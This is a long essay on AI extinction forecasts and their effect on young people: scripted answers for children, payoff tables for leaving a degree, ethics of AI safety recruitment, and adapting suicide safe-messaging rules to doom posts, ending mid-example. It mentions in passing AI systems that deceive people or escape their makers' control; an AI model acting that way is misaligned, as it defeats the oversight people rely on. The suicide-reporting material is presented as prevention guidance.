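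Teachers could adapt the questions Children's Mercy suggests for spotting fakes, such as where something came from, who made it and whether it appears elsewhere. A class of 15-year-olds watching a clip of a researcher saying "ten per cent" could ask what event he means, by when, what he bases the figure on and who disagrees. They could do the same for a clip of Yann LeCun saying he isn't worried at all.

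### Three answers to "Will AI kill us all?"

Before answering, the adult should find out what prompted the question. Bernard and McNall suggest asking, "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?" The child's real fear is often smaller than the headline, but the answers here are meant for cases where it isn't.

To a **five-year-old**, a parent might say:

"You're safe here with me. Some grown-ups worry that computers could get too clever and do bad things, and lots of people are working to stop that. That's a job for grown-ups, not for you. Shall we read another story?"

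This answer leaves out extinction, probabilities and the experts' arguments, but it doesn't say "no". If the child asks again, a parent who thinks the risk is tiny can say, "No, I really don't think so." One who thinks it is serious can say, "I hope not. It isn't happening now." The experts in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also thought it wasn't happening now, and the article cites an international safety report's finding that current systems could not make humanity lose control. The parent should not say "not for a very long time", because some researchers expect the danger soon. Nor should the parent claim that the grown-ups have already fixed the problem.

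A **ten-year-old** can hear about the disagreement:

"Some people who build AI think it could, and others think they're wrong. Nobody knows for certain, and nobody has worked out a date. The worried ones are worried because AI is getting cleverer quickly and sometimes does things its makers didn't want. People are trying to make it safer, and some of them want new laws. I worry about it a bit too, but I think you'll grow up. What do you think?"

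The answer explains the fear without describing how anyone would die. It leaves out percentages because a child who hears "ten per cent" may remember only that a scientist gave a number for everyone dying. A parent who puts the risk at 10 or even 30 per cent can honestly include "I think you'll grow up". A parent who expects the worst cannot, but could say "I really want you to grow up, and I'm working on it", if that is true.

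Bernard and McNall suggest telling children this age that clever people are worried and "that's exactly why they're slowing down" and adding more safety checks. In September 2026 several company heads said that development should slow down, but that doesn't mean they have slowed down. A child who later learned that the companies had kept racing would feel deceived. An equally short alternative is "Some of them say they should slow down, and people are trying to make sure they do."

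A **fifteen-year-old** who asks should get the adult's real opinion:

"It could. I'd guess there's maybe a one-in-twenty chance in your lifetime. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent this technology, says 10 to 20 per cent, but he also says any number like that is a wild guess. Yann LeCun, who won the same prize for the same work, thinks it's much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The worry is that companies may build something much more capable than us before anyone knows how to control it. That isn't inevitable, because people can still change what the companies do. You don't have to fix this yourself. If you want to read about it, let's each find someone we disagree with. And if it's ever keeping you awake, you can wake me up."

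Axios reports both men's views, along with an estimate of 99.99 per cent from Roman Yampolskiy, another AI safety researcher. A parent who left him out of a longer conversation would be hiding one end of the range. The answer doesn't explain how an AI might kill people, but a teenager who asks should get a straight reply. The parent should not say that experts agree, or that everything depends on the teenager joining a campaign. "You don't have to fix this yourself" still lets a teenager help if they want to.

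A teacher could use almost the same words with a class of 15-year-olds, but should describe the range of views instead of giving a personal estimate. If a pupil asks what the teacher thinks, "I'd rather you worked out your own view first" is an honest reply. The last line should name an adult at school whom pupils can talk to, in place of the parent's offer to be woken at night.

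## Advising young people to change their plans

A teenager who has heard that AI might kill everyone in her lifetime may ask whether university is still worthwhile. Eliezer Yudkowsky faced a similar question in March 2023, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him for advice to students. The subject took up about five minutes near the end of a conversation of more than three hours, according to the outline on Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. "Don't expect it to be a long life", Yudkowsky said, and he told young people not to put their happiness into the far future, according to the summary in TwinMind's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Summify's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* adds that he found it very hard to advise them. He suggested being ready to help if an unexpected chance appeared, such as public support for shutting down the largest computing clusters.

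Being ready to help requires little sacrifice under any forecast. The advice not to put one's happiness into the far future is harder to apply, because it could mean seeing more of one's friends or dropping out of medical school. Someone who was 18 at the time and skipped university because of Yudkowsky's answer would now be 21, and employers still ask for degrees. Classmates who enrolled that autumn will mostly graduate in 2027. If the world carries on, listeners who took the drastic reading have to live with the consequences, though this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who named no date.

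Wong (2025) reports in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that Nate Soares puts nothing into his retirement account because "I just don't expect the world to be around". The reason Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave Wong was that he expects machines to do everything by the time he could draw on such savings, "if we're around".

### Students who left, and students who are wavering

Landymore's *AGI In the Sky* retells an August 2025 Forbes report about Alice Blair, who left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She feared she "might not be alive to graduate" because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The blog post *No Fate But What We Make* says she now writes for the Center for AI Safety. It also mentions Adam Kaufman, who left Harvard for Redwood Research, which works to prevent AI systems from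 deceiving people.

That post calls the departures a "rare dropout wave", and Hooper, on a Times of Israel blog, calls them an "exodus", but two named students are too few to justify either description. Both took jobs in AI safety, so they hadn't given up on the future, and their choice is weak evidence of what a student without such an offer should do.

Many more young people are changing their plans because of work. The figure in Stillman (2026), *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI*, comes from a CNBC and SurveyMonkey poll of August 2026. Parents are also cutting college savings, a decision in which a young child has no say. Prior (2026), in *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings*, attributes the cuts to fear of what AI will do to jobs.

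The most detailed evidence comes from mathematics. In October 2026 three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of early-career mathematicians. They had meant to question only their own department before writing it a letter, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), but the questionnaire spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions answered. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months, 9 per cent said they had become more likely to stay, and 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research.

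The question counts someone who slipped from 95 to 90 per cent the same as someone who has decided to quit. The questionnaire also passed from person to person, so discouraged people may have been more likely to fill it in. Some of the doubters are still paying to compete, since DeepTech reports that about 17 per cent of respondents spend $200 a month of their own money on the top ChatGPT subscription. The results Romero reports concern careers, so they can't show that anyone is leaving mathematics because they expect to die, though they do show how quickly AI can unsettle plans that took years to make.

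### What an adviser risks, and what a student risks

Reassuring advice about mathematics has quickly become outdated this year. In February 2026 a young reader asked a computer science blog whether to go into research, and *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026) reported Fields medallist Martin Hairer's view that mathematics was "quite 'safe'". In March a doctoral student told others not to worry too much, in *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), but warned that this answer might soon be outdated. By October Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) were writing in *Mathematics of the Future* that mathematics "could no longer be practiced the old way" even if AI stopped improving that day. According to DeepTech, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had expected people and AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis together around 2050. The proof came about a month after he made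 that prediction.

If advisers this good can be so wrong about their own field, a student should be wary of anyone who is sure what the world will be like when she graduates. If their advice is wrong, she also has to live with the consequences herself. A professor with a permanent post who says that mathematics will adapt keeps the post if it doesn't, and a forecaster who says that degrees are pointless doesn't have to look for work without one. Soares at least lives with the consequences of his own choice, which is good evidence that he is sincere. But he already has a career, unlike a 22-year-old who copies him.

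A 19-year-old student is an adult and is free to leave university for any reason, but she can't check the forecast herself, and she may defer to a famous researcher and take a remark about his own life as an instruction. Doctors separate the prognosis from the choice of treatment, and an adviser can do the same by giving the estimate, then asking what she wants from the degree before recommending anything.

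Keeping quiet can also mislead young people. A supervisor might privately expect AI to do most of the research in her field within three years, yet welcome a new student to a five-year doctorate without mentioning it. The student would reasonably conclude that her supervisor expects there to be jobs at the end. The supervisor would have said nothing false, but she would have misled someone to whom she owes more than a stranger does. One forum reader made a related complaint about older people who tell the young not to overreact, writing that young people are responding to real uncertainty and have much more at stake.

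Young people get differing advice about whether to change their plans. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had worked with the university's AI safety group, told Forbes that if AI will soon automate a student's career, each year at college shortens the time they have to work in it. Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, urged students not to drop out for a start-up, because "you can't get your college years back". Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours took a middle position in *How not to lose your job to AI* (2025), advising caution about starting long training such as a doctorate or medicine. Etingof and Gerovitch think there will still be a profession to train for, but one that values understanding and judgement more than a list of papers. In *You will be OK*, Boaz Barak expects a change like the industrial revolution, with people still disagreeing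 afterwards about whether it was good, but he accepts that things could turn out much worse.

Much of this disagreement is about jobs. Even if Jurković and Todd are both right about automation, the claim that students should drop out because of extinction risk needs a separate argument.

### Leaving a degree or finishing it

Suppose a 20-year-old has two years of her degree left and wants to know whether a grim forecast is a reason to drop out. The payoffs below are invented and are measured in good years of life.

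- If there is no catastrophe within ten years, finishing is worth five good years to her over a lifetime, through better work and more choice.
- If there is a catastrophe, the degree is worth nothing. This is generous to leaving, because a catastrophe in the ninth year would still give her several years of better work first.
- Leaving is worth one good year whatever happens, because she would spend the next two years on something she likes more.

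| Chance of catastrophe within ten years | Value of finishing | Value of leaving now | How far leaving must cut the risk to be as good as finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 1 | 7 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1 | 3 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1 | Not at all |

Finishing is worth five times the chance that no catastrophe happens, so finishing and leaving are equally good when that chance is one in five. She should therefore leave only if she puts the risk of catastrophe above 80 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent and his private figure of a little over half are both well below that.

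The break-even risk of extinction falls sharply if the degree is worth less. If AI makes the degree worth only two good years, the break-even risk is 50 per cent. If it is worth one good year or less, the student may as well leave even if she thinks extinction is impossible. A forecast about the job market can therefore change the answer as much as a forecast of extinction. A student who loves her course gains nothing by leaving, so no level of risk would favour it.

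These figures assume that her leaving doesn't change the risk. The last column of the table allows for the possibility that it does. If survival would give her another 50 good years, each percentage point cut from the risk is worth half a year to her. At a 10 per cent risk, leaving falls 3.5 years short, so she would have to cut the risk by seven percentage points to break even, which is far more than any student can expect to achieve.

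The result reverses if the student also counts everyone else's lost years. If 8 billion people would each lose 40 years, lowering the risk by about one in 90 billion would make up for the same 3.5 years. This kind of calculation always favoured speaking, and it deserves the same suspicion when applied to a student's life.

A fairer comparison is between leaving now and doing the same work after graduating. If two more years of study would double what she can contribute, she does more good by finishing, unless the catastrophe or all the decisions that matter come before she graduates. Even if the risk is 50 per cent over ten years, and the same each year, the chance of catastrophe in the first two is only about 13 per cent. So the case for leaving depends on whether she has an offer now that she couldn't get later, and good reason to think the next two years are the ones that matter. Kaufman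 may have had both, but a student who leaves without such an offer because a podcast frightened her has neither.

### Savings and children

Elon Musk has also told people that they won't need to save for retirement in a decade or two, but his reason is that AI will make everyone rich. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026), who is optimistic about AI and has money in an index fund, replies that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics. Musk and Soares make opposite forecasts, but both lead to having no retirement savings. If both are wrong, people will still need money in old age.

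Young people who put off saving because of a grim AI forecast will have less money in old age if the forecast is wrong. Suppose a 25-year-old saves $3,000 a year until she is 65 and earns 5 per cent a year after inflation. She ends up with about $362,000. If she saves nothing until she is 35 because of the forecast, she ends up with about $199,000. The delay gives her an extra $30,000 to spend between 25 and 35 but leaves her with $163,000 less at 65.

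One contributor to a forum thread on the subject pointed out that someone who thinks a long life unlikely can still sensibly save less, but also that some accounts put few limits on withdrawals. An American can put taxed income into a Roth retirement account and withdraw those contributions at any time. She can then spend the money if the forecasts get worse, but if she waits ten years to start saving, she can't recover the growth she missed.

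Another contributor to that thread has opted out of workplace pensions and put plans for a second child on hold indefinitely after shortening their timelines in 2020. Both parents still badly want the child, who might have been at school by now. In 2015 the demographer Dik Habbema and colleagues estimated from fertility models that a couple who want a 90 per cent chance of having two children without IVF should start trying when the woman is about 27, or 32 if they want one child. A woman of 30 who waits ten years to see whether a forecast comes true may find that it was wrong and that she can no longer conceive.

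Having a child can't be undone either, and the main risk falls on the child, who can't consent to it. How bad that is depends partly on whether a short life can be a good one. Julia Wise's older children were glad to be alive regardless, which is some comfort, though they can't compare their lives with never having been born. Many loving parents have accepted worse odds from disease or war than a 10 per cent risk within a decade, but if the risk were 90 per cent, it would be easy to understand why someone would decide not to have a child.

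No forecaster has the standing to tell a couple what to choose. A friend who believes a grim forecast can check that the couple hasn't mistaken "a serious chance" for certainty, point out any deadline they may be overlooking, and then say no more.

### Choices that hold up either way

The student can use the table only if she knows which row applies to her, and the experts can't tell her. She can instead ask how many good years she would lose under each option if she guessed wrong. If she finishes her degree and the catastrophe comes, she loses one. If she leaves and it doesn't come, she loses four, because she has one good year instead of five. Suppose a third option, a year's leave with her place kept open, would give her half a good year if the catastrophe comes and, allowing for the delay to her career, 4.5 if it doesn't. She would then lose half a year compared with the best choice in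 either case, which is the smallest worst-case loss of the three options.

This is the argument for preferring plans that are tolerable under both short and long timelines. Such plans include taking leave rather than withdrawing, saving something every month even if it is less than usually advised, and learning skills that more than one kind of employer wants. They also include doing some things now that people tend to postpone, such as visiting grandparents or learning an instrument. These are still worth doing if the world lasts another 50 years, and Yudkowsky's advice about happiness is sound if this is what it means.

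But hedging can be the worse choice. If the true risk is 10 per cent, the year's leave is worth 4.1 to the student, compared with 4.5 for finishing straight away. Someone with strong reasons for a particular estimate should use it instead of planning as though all estimates were equally good. There also isn't always a useful middle option. A couple either has a child or doesn't, and a student who completes only half a medical degree can't practise as a doctor.

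"Short timelines" also covers futures that call for different preparations. Savings are useless if everyone dies and may be unnecessary if Musk is right about abundance, but they would matter a great deal if AI took most jobs and governments were slow to help.

Advisers are comfortable telling students to "keep your options open" because nobody will complain about that advice later. But a student who follows it for ten years may have tried four careers without training properly for any of them. If she wants to be a surgeon and the world survives to 2040, she will have needed someone to tell her in 2026 that the long training was worth the risk.

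## Recruiting students with warnings of catastrophe

Some students hear grim AI forecasts from people who hope to recruit them to help prevent a catastrophe. An adviser who tells a medical student to finish her training usually gains little from her choice, but a recruiter who persuades her to work on AI risk instead has done what the recruiter's donors pay for. She therefore has more reason to check what the recruiter left out.

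### From a free dinner to a paid fellowship

Recruitment at universities often starts with a student club. In August 2026 the Virginia AI Security Initiative invited University of Virginia students to an introductory meeting with dinner. On its website, the group warns of existential risks and says the field needs more people "during this critical window".

Interested students can then apply for an introductory "fellowship", usually a reading course with group discussions. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team has also held workshops where participants met researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. Anyone can apply for BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a free 25-hour online course in which groups of about eight people discuss the readings. BlueDot, a nonprofit that has trained 12,000 people, calls the course a "launchpad for your AI safety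 career".

Research programmes come next, some of them paid. MATS, one of the best known, offers its summer 2027 fellows $19,200, free housing and food, and $24,000 worth of computing. A larger programme, SPAR, pairs beginners with mentors. It received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

Much of the money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs SPAR and supports university groups, announced $50 million in funding from the foundation for two years. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations at $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion in 2026, far more than any other funder it lists.

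### What has changed since 2023

The Washington Post described an earlier version of this system in July 2023, in a report that the Anchorage Daily News also ran as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). AI safety groups had formed on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe. Open Philanthropy paid some undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance. Their groups could receive up to $100,000 a year for expenses.

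Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student, planned to recruit widely and "funnel" the most promising people towards careers in the field. He emailed students about a for-credit seminar and offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. The email mentioned human extinction but not effective altruism, the movement through which he came to take the danger seriously.

Undergraduate organisers can no longer count on such salaries. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy handed its support for AI safety groups to Kairos. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) offered new groups $500 to get started and said that select graduate organisers might receive a stipend. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* still mentions stipends only for graduate students. But Kairos now supports more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 when it began.

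Campaigners have also started to look beyond elite universities. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Many applicants tell Kairos that news of the Hugging Face incident or Anthropic's Mythos model first interested them in AI safety.

### The recruiters' case

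Recruiters believe that the danger is real and that too few people are working on it. MATS (2026) calls reducing the danger one of the world's most "urgent and talent-constrained challenges". University groups seem to help bring people into the field. In a 2023 survey, people working on catastrophic risks named these groups more often than any other influence on their careers.

Recruiters can also point out that students are adults, and that banks and consultancies have long recruited them with high salaries and prestige. A student who joins a bank for the money may never hear an argument that the work matters, whereas an AI safety group at least gives her a reason she can examine. Organisers who believe that AI may kill everyone would also be less honest if they recruited her by talking about interesting maths problems instead.

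This justifies telling students about the danger but not giving them only one side, because adults can't judge an argument well without hearing the replies to it. A bank's exaggerations don't excuse a charity's, especially when the charity asks to be trusted because it isn't trying to make money.

### What the recruiter gains

An undergraduate who earned $80,000 a year for spreading the word about AI risk would have had a financial reason not to conclude that the risk was overblown. Most organisers no longer face that conflict of interest, but their sponsors still measure success by how many people enter the field. Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. It's much harder to count the students who studied the arguments carefully and concluded that the critics were right, though a good course should produce some.

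Kairos also finds that its most promising participants now start useful work within about five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to expect. It mainly credits a stronger sense of urgency, which has led more people to make "highly risky lateral moves" such as leaving university. This has made Kairos more eager to invest in students. Kairos benefits when students act quickly, but the students take most of the risk.

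Many recruits also end up at the companies whose work frightened them. BlueDot's list of its alumni's employers begins with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Washington Post noted that Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was married to a co-founder of Anthropic. Some people think safety researchers do the most good inside these companies, while Yoshua Bengio has urged them to leave. Students should hear about this disagreement before they apply.

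### Courses, retreats and doubt

A former president of an effective altruism group at a selective American university described in 2023 how recruitment had worked on him. Three months after joining, he flew to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat, where nearly everyone told him AI safety was the most important cause. He had no time to look up counterarguments and went home convinced, but months later he decided he had been duped.

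He had also recruited others. At the end of one introductory course, he asked five participants to name the world's most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, although neither had any background in AI, two said global health and one said climate change. He encouraged the two who named AI safety to apply for conferences and workshops, and didn't follow up with the other three. If organisers do this every term, the people who disagree will drift away. The group will then come to agree about AI even if no one changes their mind, and a newcomer may mistake that agreement for evidence.

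The head of a team that supports such groups replied that she shared many of his concerns. She wrote that her team questions would-be organisers about counterarguments, and that one of its most common reasons for rejecting groups is that the organisers agree with the ideas without understanding them. She defended retreats because they give people time to think about big decisions, but wanted participants to have other communities to return to.

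A student at Carnegie Mellon University gives a more mixed account in *Are we cooked?* (2026). In March he attended a weekend workshop organised by the MIT and Harvard groups. On the first evening, a speaker from Anthropic asked the audience to estimate the chance of AI killing more than a billion people under various conditions. The next day the student talked and thought about AI from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. Speakers stressed that time was short, and people questioned whether his planned academic career would have enough impact. When someone remarked on how he talked about "true knowledge", he wondered whether his doubts about AI replacing researchers were just "coping".

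He felt "alone" for days afterwards, and learned that other people felt the same after these workshops. But he was glad he had gone and still planned to go to graduate school. He also argued that people who expect superintelligence within a few years should campaign for regulation, and found that many of the researchers there agreed.

He was probably not unusual in keeping his own plan. UBC AI Safety's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that organisers at the University of British Columbia knew of about seven former participants working in AI safety, though one organiser had expected more. Even the former president who felt duped suspected that he was overestimating organisers' influence, since the most committed members had often held similar views before they joined.

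Sociologists have found similar resistance to much more controlling recruiters. Eileen Barker studied people who attended residential workshops near London in 1979 run by the Unification Church, often called the Moonies. Only about one in ten attendees joined, and fewer than one in twenty were still members two years later. Intense weekends evidently don't overpower most adults. They may still work best on people who are lonely or have just left home, and a group that cares about its members should watch for that.

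The choice of readings may shape a student's views more than any weekend event. Mukobi's plan for Stanford was to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect the group's reputation. That also kept away some of the people best able to explain what was wrong with the readings. His Stanford colleague Paul Edwards, who taught a class on human extinction, worried that writers in the field relied on online forums to review their work, in an "alternate universe" without academic experts.

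BlueDot Impact's course outline now includes "Examining the objections", the seventeenth of 18 topics that come before a final unit called "Start Contributing". The title doesn't make clear whether the objections are to the forecasts or to the proposed remedies. Participants who first encounter the objections after four units on the danger and how to respond to it will find them harder to take seriously.

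### What students should know before they agree

Medical researchers must meet a stricter standard than recruiters. The Belmont Report of 1979, which shaped American research ethics, requires that volunteers have the relevant information, understand it and agree freely. It treats an excessive reward as undue influence. Recruiters don't need formal consent to offer students a free dinner, but these conditions matter more as they ask for more. A student about to give up a degree should know who is paying for the advice, what the best critics say, and how likely she is to find a job.

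Hiding the purpose of an event is the plainest breach. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California allowed two former members of the Unification Church to sue it for fraud. Its recruiters had denied being religious when they invited the pair to dinner and then to a rural retreat. Mukobi's email was much more open, because it mentioned extinction and described the seminar accurately. Still, students might have wanted to know about the movement behind it, as they would if a church paid for a course on ethics. The climate group Extinction Rebellion was blunter and called its standard recruitment talk "Heading for Extinction and What to Do About It". The title made the talk's purpose clear, though it didn't guarantee that the content was accurate.

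Job prospects are easier to check. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) shows that 2,203 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and 126 received offers, or 5.7 per cent. MATS also says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 work in the field. If that holds for the new fellows, about 4 per cent of the applicants will get such a job through the programme. Others will get one by another route or on a later attempt.

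Beginners have few jobs to apply for in AI safety. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 openings advertised by eight organisations in the field on 17 June, of which about four (6 per cent) were open to people early in their careers. The count excluded the leading AI companies and unadvertised jobs. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the field is short of senior managers and of people who already know the subject well.

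The claim that "the field needs people" can be true and still mislead a 19-year-old who takes it to mean "the field has a job for you". In a forum discussion, the manager of a job board argued that organisations can need more people without having enough managers to supervise them. In reply, another contributor compared the field to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. A lack of managers may explain the shortage of jobs, but the students who respond to recruitment still need to know about the shortage.

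### Rules for recruiting adults

Groups could meet most of these objections without softening what they believe about the danger:

- They should present the best objections early, preferably through someone who holds them. BlueDot covers objections late in its course. A safety group could invite a sceptical professor in the second week and ask members to state that professor's case fairly.
- Organisers should say who funds them and what the funder hopes students will do. Kairos has announced its grant publicly, but a student at a free dinner is unlikely to have read the announcement, so the organisers should tell her there.
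- Recruiters should give the odds of getting a place or a job whenever they say that the field needs people. MATS already publishes its selection figures in detail.
- A programme may close applications on a fixed date, but nobody should tell a student that she must choose a career now because the world may end soon. An organiser who thinks time is short can say so, then suggest that she wait a few weeks and talk to someone outside the group. Kairos treats fast career changes as a success, which pulls the other way.
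- Members should be able to change their minds without losing their friends. A reading group run by Columbia University Effective Altruism offers participants a "graceful exit", and Kairos will let people opt out of a database it is building to share information about candidates. Organisers should also keep inviting people who decide that something else matters more.

### Stricter rules for teenagers

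Two linked programmes, Leaf and Non-Trivial, recruit talented secondary-school pupils worldwide and teach them about AI and several other subjects. Leaf (2026) reports that 684 teenagers completed its selective courses this year and 125 completed Non-Trivial's summer fellowship, which awards research grants and scholarships. Carina Initiatives is the main funder, and some parents pay tuition. Leaf plans to reach 1,600 students through the courses and fellowship next year.

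Schools help to advertise the two programmes. In April 2026 a British school's website carried a flyer in which Leaf promised mentors from Oxford, Cambridge and the Ivy League and help with university applications. The programmes have also referred alumni to outside organisations more than 1,500 times this year, and some alumni have gone on to work with AI safety groups, including the campaign group PauseAI. A parent reading the flyer might reasonably expect only ordinary academic enrichment. Applicants have also signed up for more than 15,000 newsletter subscriptions from six organisations by ticking a box on the application forms. A 16-year-old competing for a place may tick it hoping it will help, so the form should say that it makes no difference.

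*Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, a 2020 forum post, suggested that younger people might be easier to "convert" because "they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting". That is also the best reason for caution about recruiting them. The post also raised the concern that thinking about AI risk could disorient them. One reader objected to the word "convert", and another pointed out that good pupils often want to please adults and may endorse views they don't hold strongly. A third recalled that a summer camp for such pupils had accepted help from a man who was later credibly accused of serious abuse. An organisation that helped run the camp said it did not believe any student had been harmed, but called the decision to let him help unwise.

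Non-Trivial says that nobody reported harm from the content, ideology or personal dynamics of its winter research programme, which 417 pupils completed. That is encouraging, but some harm takes longer to show. The former group president, who was already at university, took months to decide that he had been misled.

The rules for recruiting minors into armies offer a useful minimum standard. A United Nations protocol adopted in 2000 requires countries that accept volunteers under 18 to make sure they join freely, understand their duties and have their parents' informed consent. British recruits can join the army at 16 but may leave at any time before they turn 18. A course in AI safety is far less dangerous than military service, but its organisers could easily offer similar protections. They could tell parents plainly who funds the course and that it covers human extinction, have a trained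 adult present at every event, and wait until pupils are 18 before referring them to campaigns or employers.

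## Safe messaging rules for vulnerable audiences

Someone who posts publicly about AI catastrophe can't ask for parental consent or have a trained adult present. A few readers may be severely depressed or thinking about suicide, and the writer can't know which ones. Journalists face the same problem when they report a suicide, and health bodies have written rules for them, called safe messaging, to prevent further deaths.

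Anyone having suicidal thoughts can talk to someone now. In the United States, people can call or text 988, and in the UK and Ireland they can call Samaritans on 116 123. The International Association for Suicide Prevention lists services in other countries.

### How reports of suicide affect readers

The main evidence of harm comes from *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020), a review of 31 studies that compared deaths before and after media reports of real suicides. Its main results are based on the 20 studies least likely to be biased. After the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 18 per cent). Most of these studies covered about a month. When reports said how the celebrity had died, deaths by the same method rose by 30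 per cent.

General reporting of suicide had no clear effect. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2 per cent rise in suicides, which could easily be due to chance. This result is weaker because it comes from five studies that mostly looked only one day ahead, and helpful articles may have cancelled out harmful ones. But it suggests that the harm depends on how journalists report a suicide, and that merely mentioning suicide is not dangerous.

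These studies can't rule out other causes, and some that found no effect may never have been published. But *Preventing suicide* (2023), the World Health Organization's guidance for the media, reports that after Austria's largest newspaper covered a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose most in the regions where the paper had the most readers, which is hard to explain as coincidence.

Other stories about suicide may protect people. Niederkrotenthaler and other researchers in Vienna published the first evidence of this in 2010. They studied 497 articles about suicide from Austria's 11 largest newspapers. For each article, they compared the suicide rate in the paper's main sales area in the week after publication with the rate in an earlier week. One group, about 9 per cent of the articles, mostly described people who had thought about suicide but found another way through a crisis. The weekly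 rate fell by an average of 0.08 deaths per 100,000 people after these articles and rose after each of the other three groups. The researchers named this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of killing himself.

The link was weak, with a correlation of −0.11, and the study could not show that the articles caused the change. Its results also suggest that adding a phone number may not make a frightening article safe. The group of articles most likely to give contact details for help also quoted experts and corrected myths, yet the suicide rate rose by 0.13 per 100,000 after they appeared. The researchers suspected that such articles often mixed good information with sensational writing.

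Later evidence is stronger. WHO cites eight randomised trials in which material about coping had protective effects, and a meta-analysis that found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. The early trials recruited from the general population or online, according to *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, so they provide less evidence about people who are seriously ill. WHO also describes a song by the American rapper Logic named after a suicide prevention line's phone number. During the 34 days when the song drew most attention, the line received over 9,000 more calls than expected, and 245 fewer people died by suicide, a fall of 5.5 per cent.

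WHO's guidance on reporting suicide has 14 recommendations. Journalists should say where readers can find help, report how people have coped, and take particular care when reporting on celebrities. They should not describe the method or place, quote suicide notes, reduce a death to one cause, lead the news with it, or present suicide as a solution to problems. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of such guidelines from 11 countries. After the guidelines came out, articles were 33 per cent more likely to leave out the method. Only three of the studies counted suicides, too few to show whether guidelines save lives.

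### Adapting the rules to AI

Mental health bodies, newsrooms, forums and AI safety groups do not appear to have written anything similar for AI forecasts. ControlAI's guide is about persuading people. PauseAI has a page on why extinction risk is hard to raise, believe and act on, but it is meant to help campaigners be "more convincing, effective and empathetic". The rules below are therefore adapted from WHO's, and nobody has tested them.

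The evidence on suicide reporting does not transfer directly. A report of a suicide describes something a reader could copy, and a forecast of extinction doesn't. What a careless forecast may share with a careless suicide report is the suggestion that there is no way out, and hopelessness is a known risk factor for suicide. That is reason enough to keep the rules that cost little:

- Say where to find help, above all in posts that voice despair or are likely to reach teenagers. A crisis number under every news story about AI could backfire by implying that suicide is a common response to the news, and WHO warns against making suicide seem normal.
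- Never present death as a way out. Even a writer who expects the worst has no reason to suggest that anyone should die sooner, and should not joke about it.
- Show people who live with the fear. Someone who still takes the danger seriously but sleeps, works and sees friends is a better example than someone who has stopped believing in it, because a frightened reader may not be able to stop. WHO prefers several such people to one hero, whom a reader in crisis may feel unable to match.
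- Begin with the truth and leave out the myth. Readers tend to remember the myths in "myths versus facts" articles, so "Nobody has calculated a date" is better than repeating a false date in order to deny it.
- Look after the people involved. WHO suggests letting interviewees see their accounts before publication, which would suit a campaigner who has told a reporter about months of insomnia. It also asks news organisations to support staff who cover suicide, and forum moderators who read despairing posts every day may need the same.

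WHO's advice on the prominence of suicide stories does not apply well to AI forecasts. WHO asks newspapers to keep suicide stories off the front page, and the public usually loses little as a result. But a warning that AI may kill everyone is useless if the people who could act on it never see it. WHO also advises against using the word "suicide" in most headlines. A newspaper that kept "extinction" out of its headlines would mislead readers about what the articles say.

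The rule against describing methods partly applies to AI forecasts. Gary Marcus is entitled to ask how an AI could kill everyone, so forecasters should explain it somewhere, but they needn't describe people dying.

The rule that messages should offer hope is the hardest to apply to AI forecasts. Good evidence shows that suicide is preventable, so the WHO can ask journalists to present it that way. Nobody has comparable evidence that an AI catastrophe is preventable, and a writer who thinks one is almost unavoidable would have to lie to offer hope. A fairer rule would forbid writers to claim more certainty than they have.

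### A doom post, rewritten

Suppose a researcher posts this invented message:

> It's over. I work on AI safety, and I think there's a 40 per cent chance that AI kills everyone by 2036. No company knows how to control what it's building. None of us will grow old. All that's left is to say goodbye.

Under the adapted rules, it might become:

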